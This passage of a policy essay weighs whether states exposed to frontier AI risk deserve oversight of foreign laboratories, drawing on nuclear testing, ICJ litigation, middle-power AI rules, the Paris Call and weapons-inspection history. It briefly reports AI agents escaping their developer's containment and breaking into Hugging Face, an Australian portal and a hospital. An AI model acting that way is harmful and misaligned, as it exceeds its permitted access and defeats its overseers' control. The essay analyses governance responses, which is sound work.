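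Compensation took decades. France passed a law to compensate nuclear test victims in 2010, but in its first seven years only 3 percent of 1,216 applications succeeded. By 2025, after parliament had relaxed the conditions, the state had paid €108 million on 1,538 claims. LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that parliament adopted a much more generous law on 1 December 2026, after the government had tried to rewrite it. The new law could cost €2.3 billion over ten to twenty years, according to Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026).

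The Polynesian case counts against the argument that safety can be left to the host state because its own citizens are in danger too. The citizens in danger there lived about 16,000 kilometres from Paris and were a tiny share of the electorate. An AI catastrophe would be different if it killed people in Washington as readily as in Nairobi. But smaller accidents might well harm people whom the host government can easily ignore, and a government that expects a warning to cause alarm has a reason to withhold it.

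### Arsenals before the Court

Fallout had reached Australia, but missiles in their silos had not harmed anyone, so the states exposed to them had to object to a risk. They began by seeking a legal opinion. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The Court answered in July 1996 that doing so would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not decide whether this was also true in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

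The exposed states also got the Court's confirmation, in the same opinion, that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. Later courts have relied on this as support for the duty to prevent harm. The Court also held unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it set no deadline and did not appoint anyone to check compliance.

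The Marshall Islands, independent by then, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate. In April 2014 it brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three without ruling on disarmament, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The Court reasoned that a dispute exists only if the other state knew, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had said at a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing in their legal duties, but the Court thought this too general to make any one of them aware of a dispute. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case it was eight to eight, and the president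 again broke the tie.

Several dissenting judges objected that the Court had never required such awareness before. Their criticism seems fair, since the lawsuit itself made the opposition clear. Still, before suing over AI, an exposed state should send the host a formal note that says which conduct it objects to and which duty it thinks the host has broken.

An exposed state that sues should also expect the host to withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Within eight months of being sued by Australia and New Zealand, France withdrew from the treaty on which they had based their claims. Britain changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 2017 to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also agree to take part.

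### The prohibition treaty

The February 2014 conference in Mexico was the second of three on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Norway held the first in 2013 and Austria the third in December 2014. Participants heard from doctors and relief organisations that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion in a populated area. Delegates from countries without nuclear weapons concluded that the danger concerned them too, because the effects would cross borders. None of the five recognised nuclear powers attended the first two conferences, and only two of them, the United States and Britain, attended the third.

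In July 2017 these efforts produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, possess or use them. The treaty received votes from 122 countries, and by September 2026 it had 75 members and 25 further signatories (Kawasaki, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did "not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that it disregarded the realities of international security and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate. They lost none of their weapons, because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

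The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They declared nuclear weapons a threat to "the security of every state" and called deterrence a fallacy, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The countries that caused most of the harm are outside the treaty, so the members must raise the money themselves. The middle-power treaty on superintelligence would face the same problem if the United States and China refused to join, which is why its designers added sanctions.

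### Who lets inspectors in

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, provides for inspections, but mostly of countries without nuclear weapons rather than those whose weapons people fear. Members without the bomb promise not to acquire it, and they accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations to weapons. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had exploded a bomb before 1967. These five promise to negotiate about disarmament but do not have to admit inspectors.

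Each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has volunteered some civilian facilities for international inspection. Each state chooses which facilities to list, excludes any it considers important to national security, and may withdraw facilities later. The International Atomic Energy Agency then selects a few to inspect. The United States and Britain first made this offer in 1967, because countries such as West Germany and Japan had complained that inspections would put only their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The offer addressed this concern about commerce and fairness without giving inspectors access to any warheads.

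*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) draws a warning for AI from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose monitoring applies largely to regional powers, while great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive. This is true of the agency but too strong as a general statement. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, with Soviet inspectors living beside a rocket plant in Utah and American inspectors beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. But each side accepted them to reassure a rival that had missiles of its own to trade. Ireland, like every other country, benefited when the arsenals shrank, but no Irish official had a right to see the inspection reports.

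An AI agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, like the one the Future of Life Institute recommended in 2023, could easily repeat this arrangement. Inspectors would check data centres in Norway and Kenya for secret frontier AI development, while laboratories in California and Beijing would choose what to open to inspection.

### The record in brief

In 1967 the Latin American states made their region a nuclear-free zone, and all five recognised nuclear powers later gave them a binding promise not to attack or threaten them with nuclear weapons. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention requiring states to promptly notify other states of any reactor accident that may affect them. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional under the convention, but all five nuclear powers have said they would report them.

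| What the exposed asked for | What they got | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| An end to nuclear tests, 1954–63 | A ban on all tests except underground | Public protest and a bargain between the superpowers |
| An end to French atmospheric tests, 1973 | Two more series, then a binding promise to stop | A lawsuit, protest and a French alternative |
| A halt to French underground tests, 1995 | No ruling; France ended the series early | Protest |
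| Safety from nuclear attack in Latin America | Binding promises from five nuclear powers | A regional treaty |
| Warning of nuclear accidents, 1986 | A duty for reactors, a voluntary promise for weapons | A treaty after a disaster |
| Court-ordered talks on disarmament, 2014 | Dismissal | A lawsuit |
| A ban on nuclear weapons, 2017 | A treaty without any nuclear-armed state | A majority vote |

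Exposed states obtained the most when the nuclear powers could meet their demands without giving up nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The bans on atmospheric tests fit this finding well, since the nuclear powers could test underground instead. No state in the table obtained inspection or veto rights.

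### Whether the precedent supports the objection

The objection can be set out in three lines:

1. Nuclear-armed states have exposed other countries to catastrophe.
2. They have never had to answer to those countries for it.
3. Therefore exposure to catastrophe gives a country no right to oversight.

Line 2 is false for testing and close to true for arsenals. Even if it were true for both, line 3 would follow only if countries generally got whatever they have a right to, which hardly anyone believes. The record of what powerful states have got away with is evidence about their power, not about other countries' rights. France ignored the 1973 order because nobody could make it obey, and the people of Rongelap did not lose their right to safety when the Trusteeship Council declined to protect it.

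A lawyer might defend the objection better by appealing to customary international law, which grows out of what states do when they also accept it as law. If nuclear powers have kept their arsenals closed for eighty years and other states have accepted this, custom gives nobody a right to inspect them. The defence succeeds against a customary right of inspection, but it doesn't show that custom approves of the exposure, since most of the world's governments have voted for a treaty that condemns it. It also doesn't affect the duty to warn, which the International Court of Justice applied to Albania's mines in 1949, or the duty of care, which the Court confirmed in its nuclear weapons opinion.

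Most people would probably find it absurd for Peru to have a right to supervise American missiles, and a philosopher might rely on that judgment instead. But the judgment doesn't extend to a common regulator, which the United States itself proposed in 1946. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities and inspected the rest, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the controls were working, which is partly why the Soviet Union refused. The plan may have been unrealistic or even insincere, but hardly anyone thought international control absurd. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that many scholars and policymakers of the time preferred an international monopoly.

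The precedent is more awkward for some of the countries that signed the September call. Norway, Germany, Canada and Australia rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence and have not joined the prohibition treaty. If exposure justifies a common regulator for AI, they need to explain why it doesn't justify one for the arsenal that protects them. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union exploded more than four hundred nuclear bombs, doesn't have this difficulty because it has joined the treaty.

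### Where AI differs

The allies' best answer is that an arsenal protects them. Believers in deterrence think the threat of catastrophe prevents war, so the danger is part of how the weapon works, and inspection might weaken the protection. An AI system that escapes from a test protects nobody. Its developer wants to prevent the accident as much as anyone does, though it may not be willing to give up as much to do so. So a person can accept secrecy about a submarine's location and still reject secrecy about why an AI agent broke into a hospital.

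The difference shrinks if the host treats its lead in AI as a deterrent. Officials in Washington might say that China would be bolder if it knew how capable the best American models were, or where they fail. That would be a reason to withhold some test results, especially about cyber weapons, which lose their value once the target knows about them. But it would not be a reason to conceal an accident, which the five powers have said they would report even for nuclear weapons.

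Private ownership also makes AI easier to oversee in some ways. Frontier developers are mostly companies that sell to the public, and companies are used to inspectors. German and Japanese power companies have admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency for decades. Companies can also lose foreign customers, which the French nuclear force did not have. But a company has trade secrets to protect as well as military ones, and its government may not know what the company is doing. The host government can also reclassify the work as military. If the United States brought its laboratories into a defence programme, it could argue, as France did in 1973, that the dispute concerns national defence and no court may hear it.

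AI development most closely resembles nuclear testing. A stored warhead harms another country only if somebody decides to launch it or makes a serious mistake. The Castle Bravo test harmed the Marshallese, although nobody had decided to attack them, because the bomb was more powerful than its designers expected. Losing control of an AI system would be an accident of this kind, and the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Australian portal were already out of their developer's control. Concentration of power is more like holding an arsenal, just as it was more like arming in Nozick's example. If this comparison is right, critics have chosen the less suitable precedent, arsenals, for the accidents that exposed states fear most.

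The comparison with tests also has a weakness. Australia could measure the fallout and tell the Court how much had reached its food. Frontier AI has so far led to some break-ins but no catastrophe, so an exposed state has to rely on the possibility of much worse harm. The Court accepted a possibility of damage in 1973, but only for a temporary order, and fallout from earlier explosions had certainly arrived by then.

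In 1963 and again in 1974, the nuclear powers gave up a way of testing that endangered outsiders but continued to test. This history suggests asking for a similar rule for AI, under which developers would test dangerous agents only in environments cut off from the open internet. Developers would lose some realism and speed but could keep building their models. Outsiders would also need evidence that the containment works, because OpenAI believed it had contained the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Buffet counts 42 leaks of radioactive gas from France's underground tests.

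## Middle powers that build AI and exempt their own security services

If Canada asked OpenAI for evidence that the company's containment works, an American official could ask for the same evidence about Cohere, the Canadian developer. People who call middle powers hypocrites usually mean one of three things. A country may *run the same risk*, because it is building advanced AI too. It may *refuse the same inspection* that it wants others to accept. Or it may want oversight *for commercial gain*, to hold back competitors it can't catch. One of these complaints can apply to a country without the others. Kenya, for example, might well turn American inspectors away, but it has no laboratory that endangers Americans.

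### What hypocrisy does to a claim

A hypocrite's criticism can still be correct. If the family next door to the woman with the dynamite keeps gas cylinders against the shared wall, her dynamite is just as dangerous, but she can reply that the family is in no position to lecture her. G. A. Cohen, in a 2006 essay on who may condemn terrorists, argued that critics can lose the standing to condemn an act if they have done the same thing or helped to bring it about, even though the act remains just as wrong. R. Jay Wallace thinks hypocrites are at fault because they treat people unequally, protecting their own conduct from the scrutiny they apply to everyone else's.

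Cohen and Wallace were writing about blame, whereas the exposure claim is mainly a demand for protection. The family may lose its right to scold because of the cylinders, but not its right to be told that the garage is on fire. Standing matters more for inspection, because an inspector exercises authority over the other party, and it is hard to see why the woman should let neighbours inspect her garage if they keep theirs locked.

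In 1937 the Netherlands complained to the Permanent Court of International Justice that Belgium was breaching an 1863 treaty by using a lock to feed a canal with water from the Meuse. The court rejected the complaint, partly because the Netherlands was operating a similar lock itself. Judge Manley Hudson wrote in a separate opinion that a state which keeps breaking a reciprocal duty shouldn't benefit from the other side's similar breach. This principle applies only when both sides owe the same duty and are breaking it in much the same way, and it bars complaints only from a state that is itself in breach. The United States might use it against a country with a careless frontier laboratory, but not against Kenya, which has none.

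Hypocrisy is also evidence of motive, because a government that demands an inspection it would never accept may not believe in the danger, or may want the access for something else. That gives the host a reason to care who the inspectors are, even though it doesn't make the danger smaller.

### Whether they run the same risk

Canada, France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Britain all build AI, and each has signed the September call, the Paris Call of November, or both. In December 2024, Canada announced a C$2 billion strategy for domestic computing power, including up to C$240 million for Cohere, which makes the Command models. France announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in February 2025, and its leading developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion that September. Germany has Jupiter, a €500 million supercomputer with 24,000 graphics chips, though its best-known AI start-up,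 Black Forest Labs, makes image generators. In 2025, Britain set aside up to £500 million for a unit that backs domestic AI companies. The Emirates have developed the Falcon models, have a vast data centre project at home with OpenAI, and have promised to invest €30–50 billion in a campus in France.

These sums are small beside American ones. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres), offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion from investors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. The whole European programme comes to about 5 percent of that. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the United States had the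 equivalent of 1,079,000, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

This difference in scale largely answers the charge that middle powers run the same risk. Loss of control becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and none of the five countries has a home-grown developer at the frontier. Schwab and colleagues count Britain among the countries without a frontier developer, presumably because Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. But DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law applies to what its staff do there. Britain is therefore partly a host state and can't defend itself on grounds of scale as easily as Canada can.

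Operating at a smaller scale is a weaker excuse when the risk is misuse. Mistral lets anyone download many of its models, and a terrorist doesn't need the best model. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht considered a plan for allied countries to release open models that trail the American frontier by four months. He pointed out that every terrorist and rogue state would get each dangerous capability four months after the Americans did. A country that followed this plan would impose a serious risk on others even if its models were never the most advanced.

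Middle powers could also lose the excuse of scale. Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with real AI resources, pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. Bengio and a member of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote the proposal, which makes the charge of hypocrisy much stronger, because some of the people who warn most loudly about frontier AI also want another group of countries to build it. They could reply that a jointly governed project would be more careful, and it might be, but Washington says the same about American companies. If the project succeeded, its members would become host states and would owe outsiders such as Americans and Kenyans whatever those members now ask of the United States.

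Middle powers may never manage to build advanced AI together. Leicht guesses that a serious attempt would need about $500 billion over four years and about three million advanced Nvidia chips, whose export the US could block. He doesn't expect any government to pay its share.

### Whether they would accept the same inspection

The best evidence about domestic rules is the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July, they read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills from nineteen middle powers and the European Union. They recorded each provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded a confirmed absence. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

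Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but mostly without legal force. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, ninety let organisations assess themselves, thirty provide for an independent third party, and only six are in binding law. Two of those six, one in the EU and one in Korea, apply to the company that built the model, although the survey's abstract mentions only the EU. The counts reflect how much a country has written about a subject, which is a poor measure of how strict it is. The twenty jurisdictions are also not a random sample, so the figures don't describe middle powers in general.

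France and Germany are less hypocritical than the charge suggests. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, and presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act could therefore apply to a Mistral model that California's law would not cover. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and fine the developer. The French government cannot exempt Mistral. For France, the AI Office is an outside inspector, answerable to 27 countries, most of which have no significant developer.

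But in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against binding rules. The other governments and the European Parliament insisted on them. So France and Germany accept inspection partly because their neighbours outvoted or outargued them, which is how a common regulator should work.

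The other three have done much less. Britain's AI Security Institute tests more frontier models than most, but it has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to bind "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, but the survey found no such law two years later. Canada is expanding its own institute, which also lacks enforcement powers. A Canadian expert told the survey team that the country's voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. In the Emirates, the strongest rules come from the central bank, which supervises how banks use AI, and from a financial free zone in Dubai. None of the three countries requires developers to admit foreign inspectors.

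Countries that press for oversight abroad often have not imposed it at home. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European one can act on its findings. Korea has a binding law but signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. South Africa signed the September call although the survey found no relevant rules there, but it has no large developer to exempt.

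This gap would remain even if the difference in scale were much larger. A small laboratory poses less danger, which justifies inspecting it less often but not refusing inspection. A middle power can answer the charge by accepting reciprocal oversight. If Canada offered to open Cohere to the same inspectors on the same terms, it would lose little, since Cohere's models are far from the frontier. For the same reason, Washington might not value the offer much, but the offer would still remove an excuse for refusing oversight.

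### Exemptions for defence and national security

France and Germany have accepted inspections under the EU AI Act, but the Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is the only binding international treaty on AI, is looser. It excludes national defence altogether and lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions.

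The word "exclusively" limits the European exemption. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. The Act still covers a model that Mistral sells to both soldiers and civilians, but not a version it builds only for soldiers. Outsiders can't easily tell how many such versions exist. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey because governments often don't publish the rules, so outsiders can't tell a secret rule from no rule. Their counts therefore describe only the civilian side, and would probably look worse if defence were included.

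France and Britain were exempting their nuclear weapons from outside oversight long before AI. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, European inspectors check civil nuclear material in France, but the treaty excludes material being processed for defence. Both countries rejected the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and in 2021 Britain stopped publishing how many warheads it keeps ready for use. France now discusses its deterrent with allies, including Finland, whose president helped launch the September call. The two governments held the first meeting of a Nuclear Steering Group on 27 October, according to the Élysée. But France insists that its president alone decides whether to use the weapons, so consultation hasn't led to outside control.

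Given these exemptions, middle powers can ask to oversee only civilian AI without contradicting themselves, but the United States can then avoid oversight by reclassifying its most dangerous project as military. If they ask to oversee military AI as well, they demand oversight that France and Britain have always refused to accept themselves.

States could answer the charge of hypocrisy in part by agreeing to report a military system's accidents while keeping its purpose secret. France and Britain already accept this distinction for nuclear weapons, so they could promise to give warning of an escaped military model without disclosing its purpose. But inspecting a military laboratory to check its containment would be much harder to reconcile with the exemptions, and on this point the charge is largely correct.

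### The Paris Call

France avoids the problem in its own proposal by asking for little. President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 with six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies that signed, including Mistral, Cohere, Japan's Sakana AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and Sakana AI no longer appeared in the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

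The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. For OpenAI this most naturally means an American authority, so Norway gets no power over a laboratory in California. A lawyer might argue that competent authorities also include those of any country where a company sells its model. That reading would let Norway set conditions for its own market, which it is already allowed to do.

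In the declaration, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could keep the promise by carrying on as before. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is firmer and covers training and internal use, where the summer's incidents began. The declaration sets no shared limits on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks means of enforcement.

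The most useful parts for exposed states concern information and warnings. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format. They also recognise the value of governments sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of clear legal liability for large-scale cross-border damage, but they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French and Dutch copies list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy doesn't, possibly because Ottawa posted an earlier draft.

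Whatever its weaknesses, the Paris Call isn't hypocritical. Macron asks American companies to answer to their own authorities, just as Mistral answers to Europe's, and he asks nobody to admit a foreign inspector. A government would be hypocritical if it applied the Call to its own developers and then demanded the right to inspect another country's.

### Whether they want oversight for commercial gain

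Some documents support the suspicion that middle powers want to hold back their competitors. Abecassis and colleagues describe reliable AI as an unmet market need, and argue that bridge powers have structural advantages in meeting it because customers trust their courts and data protection. They also think that frontier models would give bridge powers "valuable cards" in later negotiations over AI. A strict international safety standard would increase the value of a product that sells on reliability. Abecassis and colleagues are open about these interests, which are not disreputable, but an American competitor would be foolish to ignore them.

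The small size of middle powers' AI companies makes it easier to suspect these countries of seeking oversight for commercial gain. A rule that slows everyone hurts a country whose companies lead the market but may help one whose companies are behind. The smaller Mistral is compared with OpenAI, the more France could hope to gain from a delay at the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 operations would add to the suspicion, since it would currently bind OpenAI but not Mistral or Cohere.

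Reciprocal oversight helps only partly, because identical rules can still have unequal effects if nearly all the regulated models belong to one side. The better remedy is to control what overseers may do with their access. Inspectors could come from countries without a significant developer, work for a common agency rather than a ministry of industry, and face penalties for passing on trade secrets. Middle powers would have to accept that the best people to inspect an American laboratory might be Kenyans or Norwegians relying on outside expertise, rather than French engineers.

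The commercial motive is also easy to exaggerate. American developers signed the Paris Call too. Norway and Finland, which launched the September call, have no developer that could plausibly overtake OpenAI. If France mainly wanted to slow its competitors, it would hardly have written a text that leaves them under American supervision.

### Whether pressing the claim is worth it

In a January 2026 essay addressed to AI safety advocates, Leicht argues that they are using middle powers for a purpose that won't succeed and that harms those countries. He doesn't accuse the middle powers of hypocrisy. His main example of why the effort won't succeed is the EU AI Act. He admits that the safety chapter of its code of practice is effective on paper, but expects developers to ask the American government for help as soon as a rule becomes a real burden. He thinks foreign regulation works best when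 few politicians are paying attention, and that AI is now far too important to escape their notice.

Leicht's second point is that a middle power has little leverage over Washington, and any it uses to make frontier AI safer for the world is unavailable for its own needs. He also thinks that advocates lose credibility at home when they put a global mission ahead of the national interest, and lose it in America when they seem to be importing European rules. He would have them work on defences against misuse and on economic strategy. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball recommend competing over how well countries adopt AI. In the interview, he proposes that a country build data centres quickly for American laboratories in exchange for the same commercial access to their models that American customers get.

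The argument is persuasive about vetoes and compulsory inspections, because Washington has refused much milder requests and a country that depends on American chips, models and military protection has good reason to limit its disputes with the United States. It is much less persuasive about warnings, since a government loses almost nothing by asking for prompt notice of an escaped agent, and the United States has already agreed to a channel with China. Leicht's own programme needs such notice, because a health ministry can't prepare its hospitals for attacks it hasn't been told about. He also treats safety and the national interest as competitors, although Australia's break-in gave its government an ordinary national reason to ask how OpenAI contains its agents.

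Events since January have only partly matched Leicht's essay. Twenty governments signed the September call, and OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common rules, which few readers of the essay would have predicted. But the American government refused, as he said it would. It is also unsettled whether European rules influence American developers. Schwab and colleagues cite one analyst, Christoph, who thinks companies can sell the same model everywhere and write more paperwork for Europe. Another, Iradukunda, replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and the European standard would become the global one. This might happen without any government giving orders to another.

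Others accept Leicht's premise about leverage but draw a different conclusion. The newsletter writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that middle powers pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and bargain for access to frontier models. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. The research group Forethought published a plan that goes further. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military strength as they can, then use it to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. That is a demand about how a foreign laboratory builds its AI, and someone would have to verify that it complied.

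Leicht acknowledges that middle powers in a strong position might one day influence frontier development again. But a country that became strong by building a frontier model would also become a source of danger to others, and could no longer say that it runs a smaller risk. It would still have something to offer in return, as the Soviet Union did when American inspectors moved in beside its missile factory. It could ask to inspect other countries by offering to accept inspections itself.

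## Inspection and espionage: Iraq, weapons treaties and access to AI laboratories

An offer to accept inspections in return would not satisfy a host that thinks the inspectors are spies. Whether this security objection succeeds depends on whether inspectors would add more risk by helping someone steal a model than they would remove by preventing accidents. Suppose a laboratory's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, and a stolen copy would have a 20 percent chance of causing one. If foreign inspectors raise the chance of theft from 10 to 15 percent, they add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, so they are worth admitting only if they cut the chance of an accident to below 4 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but weapons inspections since the 1980s give some idea of how secrets leak through inspectors and what hosts can do about it.

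### American eavesdropping through UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The commission relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments, as the United Nations (2000) noted when it planned a successor.

Early in 1999 American newspapers reported two separate spying operations. Washington confirmed much of the first, in which UNSCOM asked the United States to help intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services, because they guarded both Saddam Hussein and the hidden weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The newspapers reported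 that information from UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. American officials replied that UN resolutions had called on governments to give UNSCOM intelligence, and they blamed Iraq for using the same services to guard both Saddam and the weapons.

The second operation was worse. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a *Washington Post* report of 2 March 1999 that relied on unnamed American officials. According to the report, American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about the antennas. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy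 On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledges that the United States gathered intelligence but insists that it did so to support UNSCOM.

Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, so the spying alone didn't end them. But it badly damaged UNSCOM's remaining credibility when Russia wanted to abolish the commission. The United States gained little in return. One senior intelligence official told Time that the information "helped us only moderately", while another suggested that they couldn't be expected to ignore anything interesting they picked up.

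The second official had a point, which is why the first operation would be harder to prevent than the second. A host can find an antenna by taking a camera apart, but it can't stop inspectors from remembering what they learned while doing their job properly.

A UN panel that reviewed the inspections recommended using UN employees wherever possible, but it wanted monitoring to become "if anything, more intrusive". Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so they were not neutral about the value of inspections. UNSCOM's successor employed its own staff, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. Arms Control Today reports that its head, Hans Blix, pledged that intelligence would flow strictly "one way", from governments to the inspectors.

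An AI inspectorate could adopt both rules. It could accept a tip from Norwegian intelligence about a secret data centre and give Norway only its published findings in return. But neither rule would have exposed the antennas. A small country's inspectors might be honest and still carry a device that a larger country's spies had tampered with. The host would therefore be wise to supply the equipment, or to examine whatever the inspectors bring and keep it when they leave.

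### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

Iraq had lost a war and couldn't refuse inspectors without facing sanctions or bombs, whereas the United States could refuse them and did so in 2001. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no way to verify compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities and admit visitors to some of them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members that his government could not support the text even with changes. The negotiations then collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

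The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives two main grounds. The first is that the inspections would not catch cheats. Chemical weapons need ingredients made by a limited number of plants, which are recognisable because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, but almost any biological facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of such facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors could visit only a sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced complete or accurate information.

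The second ground was secrecy. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and thought the protocol would expose parts of it. Companies' secrets would be at risk too, because a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment may reveal why it is efficient. The draft let companies hide things from visitors, but Mahley thought visitors could infer secrets from what they still saw. A company that hid a lot might also look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion.

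Other experts disagreed. Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had told a congressional committee two weeks earlier that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security.

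Mahley's two grounds depend on each other. He objected to risking secrets for inspections that he expected to achieve nothing, which leaves open whether he would have accepted the same risk for inspections that worked. So it matters whether AI is more like chemistry or biology. Training a frontier model resembles chemistry in that it takes a great many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A finished model is more like a germ culture, since anyone who has a copy can make more and run them on far less hardware. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a large training run but very little chance of finding a stolen model.

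Mahley's point about inference applies just as strongly to AI. An engineer who visits a data centre and counts the racks can estimate how large a model the company could train next.

### Thirteen years at the gate of a Soviet missile plant

For decades the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it feared the Americans would use them for spying, according to The American Conservative. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty that brought American inspectors to the missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet ones to Utah.

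Votkinsk was a difficult case because the plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and rail cars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans needed to measure that difference without learning how the Soviet Union built its newest missile.

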